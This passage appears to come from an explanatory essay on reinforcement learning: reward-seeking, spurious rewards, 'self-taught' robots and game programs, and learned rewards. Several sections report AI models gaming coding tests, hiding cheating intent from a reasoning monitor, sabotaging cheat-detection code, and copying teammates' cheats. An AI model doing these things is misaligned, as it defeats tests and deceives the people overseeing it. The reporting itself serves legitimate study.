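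Critics replied that the distinction was not new, because *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had already separated what training selects for from what a trained system pursues. Critics also argued that Turner had stated his conclusion too broadly. He later added a note limiting it to methods such as PPO that adjust the policy directly, without planning through a model of the world.

The most serious reply is that a capable learner that understands its situation well can work out what gets rewarded, and doing that gets more reward than doing the task wherever the two differ. Suppose a model can solve 90 tasks out of 100, and could fool the grader on 5 of the other 10. A policy that aims at the tasks scores 90 and one that aims at the reward scores 95, so training favours the second policy if the model ever tries it. Turner's argument for leaving the reward out is strongest when reward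 and task coincide throughout training, which designers rarely achieve.

Turner has since conceded part of this, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward and about AI systems that seek it before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking by itself. He also argues that cheating on a task is weak evidence against his view, because a model that cheats may aim for a passing result without aiming for the reward signal.

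Some evidence supports him. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. It edited the code in well under 1% of trials. But a model could seek reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score well, and this is hard to detect because different motives can produce the same action. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward" in its reasoning may only be repeating a common phrase. The CoinRun experiment suggests a better test, which is to separate two things that coincided in training and see which one the system follows.

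### Better mathematics from random rewards

Language models bring far more to reinforcement learning than a crawling robot does. In pretraining, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and only afterwards do developers reward them for correct answers. Many use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

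The method makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the method makes none of them more likely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of eight, so the reward has little effect unless the model is already fairly capable.

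In Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), *Spurious Rewards*, this kind of training also worked with rewards that were useless or wrong. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. According to Shao and colleagues, accuracy rose by these amounts:

| What the reward paid for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
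| correct answers | 29.1 |
| answers that agreed with the model's own majority | 27.1 |
| particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| nothing, since it was random | 21.4 |
| the prescribed layout | 13.8 |

A random reward has the same expected value for every answer, so every policy is optimal. The direction of the change must therefore have come from the learning method and the model, not the reward.

Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's improvement to a habit the model already had. Qwen often worked through problems by writing computer code without running it, and these solutions tended to be better. When it was trained with useless or wrong rewards, the share of its answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other model families, often gained nothing from such rewards.

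They attributed the increase to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes within this range cancel on average, but beyond either limit there is a net push back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the token can only cross the lower limit and the only net push is upward. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

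Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it mainly strengthened memorised answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. They then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems newly generated by a program. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it.

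*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model scored poorly at first if it had memorised the answers. Part of the answer is how researchers presented the problems. Wu and colleagues found that a standard chat layout considerably lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could do without that layout. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, are too low.

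Memorisation and layout don't explain all the gains, however. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They also calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. Clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but this alone doesn't make them better. In their view, random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

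Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how much of what is learned depends on the model. They took saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training and gave each the same reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems. A copy from early in pretraining gained almost nothing from correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 percentage points on average from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. The next copy had also trained on 5 billion tokens from a more carefully chosen mixture of texts. It started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

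The last figure needs some caution because four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%, produced most of the gain. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

To rule out differences in the answers each copy wrote as the cause, Mao and colleagues also trained two copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. With another set of stored answers, the copies gained 4.5 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, since both copies had the same wrong answers rewarded by chance.

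Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Picking out the best run requires the correct answers, so this shows what random rewards can lead to but not what a designer should expect from them.

Mao and colleagues call the copies of the model that improve under random rewards "autodidactic", or self-taught, because the reward doesn't indicate which answers are correct. But people chose the texts the model had already been trained on.

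*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. The experiments still support the view that a reward can bring out what earlier training put there, but they don't show that this is all a reward does. Correct rewards produced about 18 times the gain of random ones in the copy from the end of pretraining, so the content of the reward mattered a great deal in that case. The models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

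### Cheating on coding tests

The tests that determine the reward for writing code are inherently limited, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or hard to read, as Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. Rewards for mathematics usually don't check the steps before the final answer.

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the reward is the share of three visible tests that the function passes. A program that recognises the three test lists and returns the expected results passes all three, as a proper sorting function would, so writing it is an optimal policy under this flawed reward. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, cheating like this may be the only way it can get full marks.

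Whether training leads to cheating still depends on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model too weak to produce a cheat can't learn to exploit it, and Llama 3.1 8B resisted cheating even after researchers primed it to, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Penalizing cheating can also backfire. In a 2025 study, Baker and colleagues changed the reward to penalize a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

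Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour that the reward never covered. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

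The researchers then repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The instructions apparently changed what the model learned from being rewarded for a cheat, because a model with permission was following the rules of an odd exercise rather than getting away with breaking them. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats, the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

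### Copying a teammate's cheat

Cheating can spread between models without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it.

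When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, before any work was visible. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

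Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be right. The label "accepted" may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat more often with that label than without it. The teammate's code also shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

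The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so none of these agents learned anything from a reward. They must already have tended to follow what a group accepts. Vaid suggests this tendency comes from the human text in pretraining and from training on people's preferences, but the experiments don't test this. They do show that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

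The tendency varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. This was an informal test on one project, but it agrees with Vaid's result for Claude. The ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

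Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat on new problems, mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on the next problem, where they had no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

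## What had been supplied to systems said to have taught themselves?

What a system learns depends on far more than its reward, so judging a claim that it taught itself means looking at everything people gave it. They usually supply the rules of the task or a simulator, sensors, a set of possible actions, some starting knowledge, a practice schedule, a way to restart after a failure, and a rule for when an attempt ends. With such a list, one can ask whether the system had examples to copy and how much knowledge of the task its designers built in.

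### A robot that had "no help whatsoever"

Digital Trends reported in *This Google robot taught itself to walk, with no help whatsoever* that a four-legged robot learned to walk and turn "entirely on its own" in about two hours. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a good deal of help that the same robot received.

The robot weighed about 7 kilograms, had eight motors, and sensed its motor angles and the tilt of its body. Nobody gave it a gait to copy or trained it in simulation first. Its reward at each step was

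reward = w₁ × forward movement + w₂ × sideways movement + w₃ × turning − 0.001 × (motor acceleration)²

"Forward" means the direction the robot faced at the start of the attempt, and moving the opposite way counts as negative. The three weights, which define the task, are 1, 0 and 0 for walking forward, and 0, 0 and 0.5 for turning left. The reward's last term discourages jerky motor commands.

A robot that practises only walking forward soon leaves its practice area, and somebody has to carry it back. An earlier system had needed hundreds of human interventions in a single training run. Ha and colleagues trained a separate policy for each direction, each with its own reward, so the forward and backward rewards never cancelled out. Before each attempt, a short hand-written program checked where the centre of the area was, and the robot practised walking forward if the centre was ahead or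 backward if it was behind.

Alternating between forward and backward attempts could soon have taken the robot to the edge, because it may learn one direction faster than the other. If it covered 1 metre in each forward attempt but only 20 centimetres in each backward one, every pair of attempts would move it 80 centimetres forward. The program would instead have it practise walking backward until it had passed the centre again, which would also give the weaker policy more practice.

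This only works if a half-trained policy moves the robot roughly the right way. Ha and colleagues found that after 10 to 20 attempts, the policy usually moved the robot at least a centimetre in roughly the right direction. If the robot still came too close to the edge, the attempt stopped early, but the learning method still counted the rewards the robot could have expected afterwards. Otherwise, the method would have undervalued good walking that took the robot towards the edge.

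The researchers also set limits on how far the body should tilt, 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways, and the learning method adjusted how much weight to give them. In simulated comparisons, this reduced falls during training from over 100 to about 40. When the real robot fell, it got up using a routine the researchers had written by hand. They also hung its cables from an overhead rod so it wouldn't get tangled.

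On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forward and backward in about an hour and a half. Two of three training runs needed no human intervention, and the third needed two interventions because the robot got stuck in a corner. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices, and people had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times on these surfaces, largely because the practice areas were smaller. So the headline is wrong about two of the three surfaces in the article, even counting only hands-on help. The article itself says the system "minimizes" human interventions.

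The robot did work out how to walk. Its legs are not symmetrical, and it learned to lift its feet high when walking forward and to take quick, bounding steps when walking backward. On the doormats, it also learned to shake a leg free from a crevice. Ha and colleagues thought its way of turning on the spot would have been difficult to design by hand.

The robot therefore taught itself in the sense that it had no examples to copy. It also had little built-in knowledge of walking, although the tilt limits and the stand-up routine came from people who knew how such robots fail. The article explains that reinforcement learning uses rewards, but doesn't mention the program that chose what to practise, the stand-up routine, or who wrote this robot's reward. The two hours in the headline include the robot's practice but not the researchers' preparation.

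### Gaits to copy and gaits to discover

Cassie, a person-sized robot with two legs, did have examples to copy. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots*, gave it a library of 1,331 reference gaits, one for each combination of 11 forward speeds, 11 sideways speeds and 11 walking heights. An optimisation program had calculated them in advance. The highest possible reward was 1 per step, made up of

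- up to 0.30 for matching the joint positions of the reference gait
- up to 0.58 for moving and turning the body as commanded
- up to 0.12 for low motor torque and soft footfalls

The library's movements were fixed sequences that could not respond to a push or a slippery floor, so Cassie had to learn how to correct for these to stay upright. It also practised turning, which the library did not include, and received commands for speeds of up to 2 metres per second, twice the library's maximum. Cassie therefore learned more than it could have copied from the library, but it did not discover walking on its own.

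Li and colleagues trained the robot Cassie in a simulator and varied its mass, ground friction, sensor noise and other conditions so that the policy would also work on the real machine. They introduced this variation gradually because, with the full range from the start, the policy tended to make the robot stand still, which was an easier way to avoid falling.

Newer humanoid robots can learn to walk without reference gaits. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (December 2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids on a single graphics card, then ran them on the real robots. Training took only 15 minutes because thousands of simulated robots practised at once. Designers of such systems had often used more than 20 reward terms. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, which still covered speed, turning, foot height, the angle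 of the feet, posture, an upright body, smooth movement and not falling.

| What people supplied | Google's robot (2020) | Cassie (2021) | Humanoids (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | movement in the chosen direction, minus jerky commands | matching the gait and the command, low torque, soft footfalls | matching the command, plus posture, feet, smoothness and staying up |
| Simulator | none for the real robot's training | one for training, a more exact one for testing | thousands of copies at once |
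| Actions | target angles for 8 motors | target positions for 10 motors | target positions for all joints, within their limits |
| Starting knowledge | a stand-up routine | 1,331 gaits | a default posture and left-right symmetry |
| Practice schedule | whichever direction leads back to the centre | a new command every 8 seconds, with conditions that vary more over time | a new command every 10 seconds, random pushes, and penalties that grow as the robot stays up longer |
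| After a fall | the stand-up routine, sometimes a person | the simulator restarts | the simulator restarts |
| An attempt also ends when | the robot nears the edge | about 83 seconds have passed | 20 seconds have passed |

Built-in knowledge can make a large difference even without any examples. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) simulated the same two humanoid models, but with only one robot practising at a time, as on real hardware. The robot had two advantages: its joints followed commands stiffly, which made the effects of its actions more predictable, and the learning method used mirror images of its experiences, since a step with the left leg also shows how to step with the right. With both advantages, the robot learned to walk in every run, after 12 to 14 minutes of practice and about 440 falls. Without them, it learned to walk within 83 minutes in only five of ten runs, and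 fell over 2,000 times on average.

However, a built-in stepping rhythm made almost no difference when the joints were stiff. Bohlinger and Peters tested most settings only two to four times, but the two kinds of help differed greatly in effect.

Sensors also limit what a designer can reward. A humanoid can't directly measure its own speed without outside equipment, but it can measure its acceleration, so Bohlinger and Peters rewarded it for matching a target acceleration g. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for an acceleration a is a × (2g − a). If g is 0.5, the robot gets 0.25 for matching it, 0 for standing still, 0 for accelerating twice as hard as it should, and −0.75 for accelerating at 0.5 in the wrong direction. At a steady speed the target is 0, so a second reward encourages the robot to hold the speed it estimates from its past accelerations. These estimates were reliable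 in a simulator with perfect sensors, but errors would build up on a real robot.

On real hardware, a person or machine would also have to pick the robot up 440 times. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot assists the learner, which can therefore learn with little human contact but still has a teacher. While a humanoid learns to swing, the robot teacher amplifies or damps the movement, and the training schedule mixes periods of helping, disturbing and staying still.

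### Board games without human games

Game programs were described as self-taught before robots were. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. Tesauro supplied the rules, so the program could list the legal moves for each roll of the dice and pick the one leading to the position with the highest estimated value.

The first version of TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, received only the raw layout of the board. After about 300,000 games, it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on expert knowledge. The later versions that rivalled the world's best players also used features of the position that Tesauro had designed from his knowledge of backgammon, and they looked further ahead. The first version was weaker, but it has a stronger claim to being self-taught because it was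 given less of that knowledge.

DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It played against itself, with a reward that depended only on who won. Before each move, it used the rules to work through many possible continuations, a procedure called tree search. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was likely to win, and the search used both to choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner.

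AlphaGo Zero learned from examples it produced itself. Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

### How blank was the slate?

DeepMind's researchers wrote that AlphaGo Zero had learned "starting tabula rasa", meaning from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, describes what a system can do as the result of four things: its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge and its experience. A blank slate would have a minimal learning algorithm and get everything else from experience. AlphaGo Zero, he points out, also had

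- the rules of Go and the structure of the board
- tree search
- convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board
- a procedure for using the symmetries of the board, since a position is equally good after a rotation or reflection

The people who chose these components knew Go well. One of the 17 researchers was a European champion, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo. Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which had no tree search and received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He infers that AlphaGo Zero played so well partly because it had more built in. His inference depends on the Atari program being unable to master Go, which he thinks likely but had no test results to support.

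One reply is that what DeepMind built in was small and general. The rules of Go fit on a page and contain no strategy, and tree search and convolution are useful for many other problems. AlphaZero supports this view, because it dropped the symmetry procedure, learned three games with the same method and beat AlphaGo Zero at Go. The AI researcher Yann LeCun took a similar position on machine intelligence as a whole. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten things that AI might need built in, including causality and a way of representing objects. By Marcus's account, LeCun replied that none had to be innate.

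Marcus doubts that the components are as general as they look. Go, chess and shogi all have two players, no element of chance and no hidden information. A trained program might have to start learning from scratch if the board size changed or the goal became losing. To make losing the goal, the designer would only need to swap the rewards for winning and losing, but the program would have to learn a new way of playing.

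He also expected that a system for both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, tested this prediction. AlphaZero used the real rules to look ahead, whereas MuZero learned its own model of how a game proceeds and searched with that. It matched or exceeded AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Contrary to what Marcus expected, it needed less knowledge of each game than AlphaZero, but it still had tree search and convolution, the components he had considered most important. It also could not have trained without the real game's rules, which determined which moves were legal in the current position and who had won.

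AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero taught themselves in the sense that they had no human games to copy. They started with little knowledge compared with traditional chess programs, whose designers wrote down what makes a position good, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had much more than the Atari program. "Blank slate" is an exaggeration, and the phrase in the conclusion of DeepMind's paper, "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules", is more accurate.

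### Reasoning without worked examples

DeepSeek made a similar claim about language models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic without showing it worked solutions during this training. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct final answer, which a program checked, and the other was for putting the reasoning between prescribed markers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

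People supplied the problems and the answers. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 questions in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, as well as programming tasks. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check for correctness. The model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions, and wrote 16 answers to each question, about 5.3 million answers in total.

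The starting model was already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a good deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of step-by-step reasoning. They think these examples enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

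If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, matching its initial score, a group of 16 answers has about a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer for the checker to reward.

As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions, checked its work more often and began to use the word "wait" when reconsidering a step. Guo and colleagues attribute its longer thinking to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But they report that its performance and the length of its answers both jumped after 8,200 steps, when they doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The reward never specified how to reason, but the developers set a limit on how long the reasoning could be.

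DeepSeek-R1-Zero is easy to confuse with DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for users. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because its reward did not depend on readability. For R1, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions, a language model rewrote more using these as a guide, and people checked the results. R1 learned from these examples before its reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues caution that R1's lifelike way of reasoning does not show that it has acquired human-like intelligence.

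It is wrong to say that R1 learned to reason without examples. The claim is true of R1-Zero only for the reinforcement learning stage, because its pretraining text already contained a vast number of examples. That text included a great deal of knowledge about how to solve equations, although the developers did not build in rules for solving them, as the designer of an older mathematics program might have done.

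### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also removed the prepared questions. Their language model invents programming exercises and then tries to solve them. In the simplest kind, it writes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to find the correct output. The model must then predict that output without running the program. In the second kind, it gets a program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. In the third, it must write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

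The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing an exercise, its reward depends on the share of its own attempts that succeed:

- 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − the share that succeed, in all other cases

Suppose the model attempts each exercise eight times. An exercise it solves seven times earns 0.125, one it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues say they want exercises of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the most reward for the hardest exercises that the model solves at least once.

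| What people supplied | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | win or loss | correct answer and prescribed layout | correct answer, suitable difficulty and valid layout |
| Rules or checker | the rules of Go | known answers and code tests | Python |
| Starting knowledge | tree search, convolution and board symmetry | a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens | a model already trained on text and code |
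| Practice material | none, since it played itself | prepared questions with answers | three types of exercise and one example program |
| An attempt ends with | the end of the game | a finished answer or the length limit | a finished answer |

The one example program returned its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the model could have started without it. They also wrote the instructions for inventing exercises, banned programs that might damage the computer, and excluded those that gave different outputs when run twice. Python was essential because it determined the correct answers. Without it, the model would have had to check its own answers and could have earned rewards for repeating its mistakes.

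The benefit of all this practice depended strongly on the starting model. These are average scores on tests of programming and mathematics:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

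Earlier training on code also helped. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model began 3.6 points behind the ordinary Qwen model in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead, even though both then trained only on programming exercises.

Starting from the same Coder model, the best of three systems trained on prepared problems averaged 44.3, while the system that wrote its own averaged 50.4. Llama did slightly better with prepared mathematics problems, gaining 4.5 points instead of 3.2. These systems also differed in other ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of who wrote the problems. The Qwen models' gains in mathematics need particular caution, because a related Qwen model improved even when its rewards were random. A run that kept the invented exercises but replaced Python's check results with random ones would show how much the checker contributed.

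## Can a learner write its own reward?

The model that invented its own programming exercises was still rewarded by a formula that Zhao and colleagues had written. Other systems change the reward itself. To do so, a system needs a standard for judging which rewards are better, and its independence depends on where that standard comes from.

### The designer's measure and the learner's reward

Designers usually judge a learner by the same number it receives as its reward. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed treating these as two separate numbers, and Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, worked the idea out in detail. The designer's measure records how good the outcome is. The reward is whatever makes this particular learner produce a good outcome:

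best reward = the R for which the designer's expected return is highest when the learner runs on R

If the candidate rewards include the designer's own measure, training on the best candidate does at least as well by that measure as training on the measure itself. A different reward often helps a limited learner, but it can't help one that could already find the optimal policy.

In one of Sorg's examples, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner, fish in another and walls in between. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1. To catch a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it on the way. The agent uses Q-learning and takes a random action a tenth of the time. Sorg tried many combinations of rewards for eating a fish, eating a worm and eating nothing, and scored each by the designer's measure. The best combination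 depended on how long the agent had:

- up to about 12,000 steps: a small reward for worms and none for fish
- from about 12,000 to 25,000 steps: a high reward for worms and a heavy penalty for fish
- from 26,000 steps: a high reward for fish and a heavy penalty for worms

In the middle range, the best reward reverses the designer's own preference. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Eating a worm at every one of 26,000 steps would be worth 1,040. Roughly, ignoring anything the agent eats while learning, fishing would have to bring in about 0.074 per step over the remaining 14,000 steps to match that, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. With fewer than 26,000 steps in total, learning to fish isn't worthwhile, and the penalty keeps the agent away from it.

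Sorg also gave the agent the designer's values, shifted by the constant that worked best. That agent did not switch to fish until it was given about 40,000 steps. Potential-based shaping could not have produced the reversal, because it does not change which policies are optimal.

Another of Sorg's agents forages in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer scores the agent by the number of worms it eats. The agent sees a worm only when standing on it, and it plans as if its present view were the whole state, so it can't take into account which corridors it has just searched, and extra time would not help. Sorg added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps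 ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago. The best weights he found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| rewarded only for worms | 0.09 |
| moving at random | 60 |
| rewarded for worms and for neglected actions | 745 |
| able to keep track of where it has searched | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one moving at random, because it kept returning to the same spot. In a version where the agent could see the worm from anywhere, the designed reward helped agents that planned one to seven steps ahead, but not those that planned eight, which was far enough to reach any worm.

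### Adjusting the reward while the agent runs

Testing rewards one by one becomes impossible when a reward contains hundreds of numbers. Sorg's gradient method, PGRD, adjusts them all during the agent's life. A planner turns a reward into behaviour, so the numbers in the reward can serve as adjustable settings of the behaviour, much like the weights of a neural network. At each step:

1. The agent plans a few moves ahead using its current reward, which gives each action a score.
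2. It picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.
3. It works out how a small increase in each number in the reward would have changed the probability of that pick, and adds the result to a fading record, z.
4. It receives the designer's reward r, which is 1 for a worm and 0 otherwise, and updates the numbers in its own reward, β:

new β = old β + α × r × z

Suppose α is 0.01 and the agent has just eaten a worm. If z is 0.5 for one number and −0.2 for another, the first rises by 0.005 and the second falls by 0.002. These changes make the agent's recent choices more likely next time. When r is 0, neither number changes.

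Sorg tested this in corridors where an agent had to look seven steps ahead to be sure of finding the worm. When the reward had a separate number for each of 324 combinations of situation and action, even agents that planned only one step ahead approached the best possible result within 5,000 steps. When it had only four numbers, including a weight for neglected places, agents that planned four to six steps ahead got close sooner, but agents that planned fewer steps ahead never got close.

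He then gave the agents a map with the internal walls missing. The learned reward eventually made up for the faulty map, but this took over ten times as long. The agents that used the map to make longer plans were slower.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, adjusted the reward between lifetimes instead. Starting from random rewards, their method found rewards that did nearly as well as hand-made ones and the best found by exhaustive search in three small gridworlds. Using the optimal value of each state as its reward did worse than random negative rewards. The agent had apparently found a loop of states with positive rewards and stayed in it instead of going to the goal, the same fault that made the bicycle go in circles.

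Both methods based every change on a score that the learner could not alter. PGRD can rewrite all 324 numbers in the agent's reward, but it has no step that changes the value the designer assigns to a worm.

### Surprise, progress and variety

An intrinsic reward is one that a program computes from the learner's current knowledge or skill. It doesn't depend on a score for an outside task, so it looks more like the learner's own motive.

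The simplest version rewards surprise. The learner predicts what it will observe next, acts, and compares:

reward = (observation − prediction)²

A learner can reward itself with the squared error of its own predictions, then improve its predictor. In a new corridor, the rewards might be 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, so their total never exceeds 2 and the learner soon has reason to move on. But if the corridor contains a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the learner earns 0.25 per step for as long as it watches. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes this failure, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

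Rewarding learning progress avoids it:

reward = previous error − new error

The error at the screen stays at 0.25, so watching the screen earns no reward. In the corridor, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, much as the crawler's added up to its net distance. If a designer rewarded falling errors without penalising rising ones, a learner could earn the same reward repeatedly by forgetting the corridor and learning it again. Sorg summarises experiments by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues in which learners driven by such signals mastered the easiest things first and then moved on to more complex ones.

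Other methods reward a variety of skills. In one that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018, the program draws a skill number at random for each attempt, and a second network tries to guess the number from the states the learner visits. With ten skills,

reward = ln(probability the network gives to the true number) − ln(1/10)

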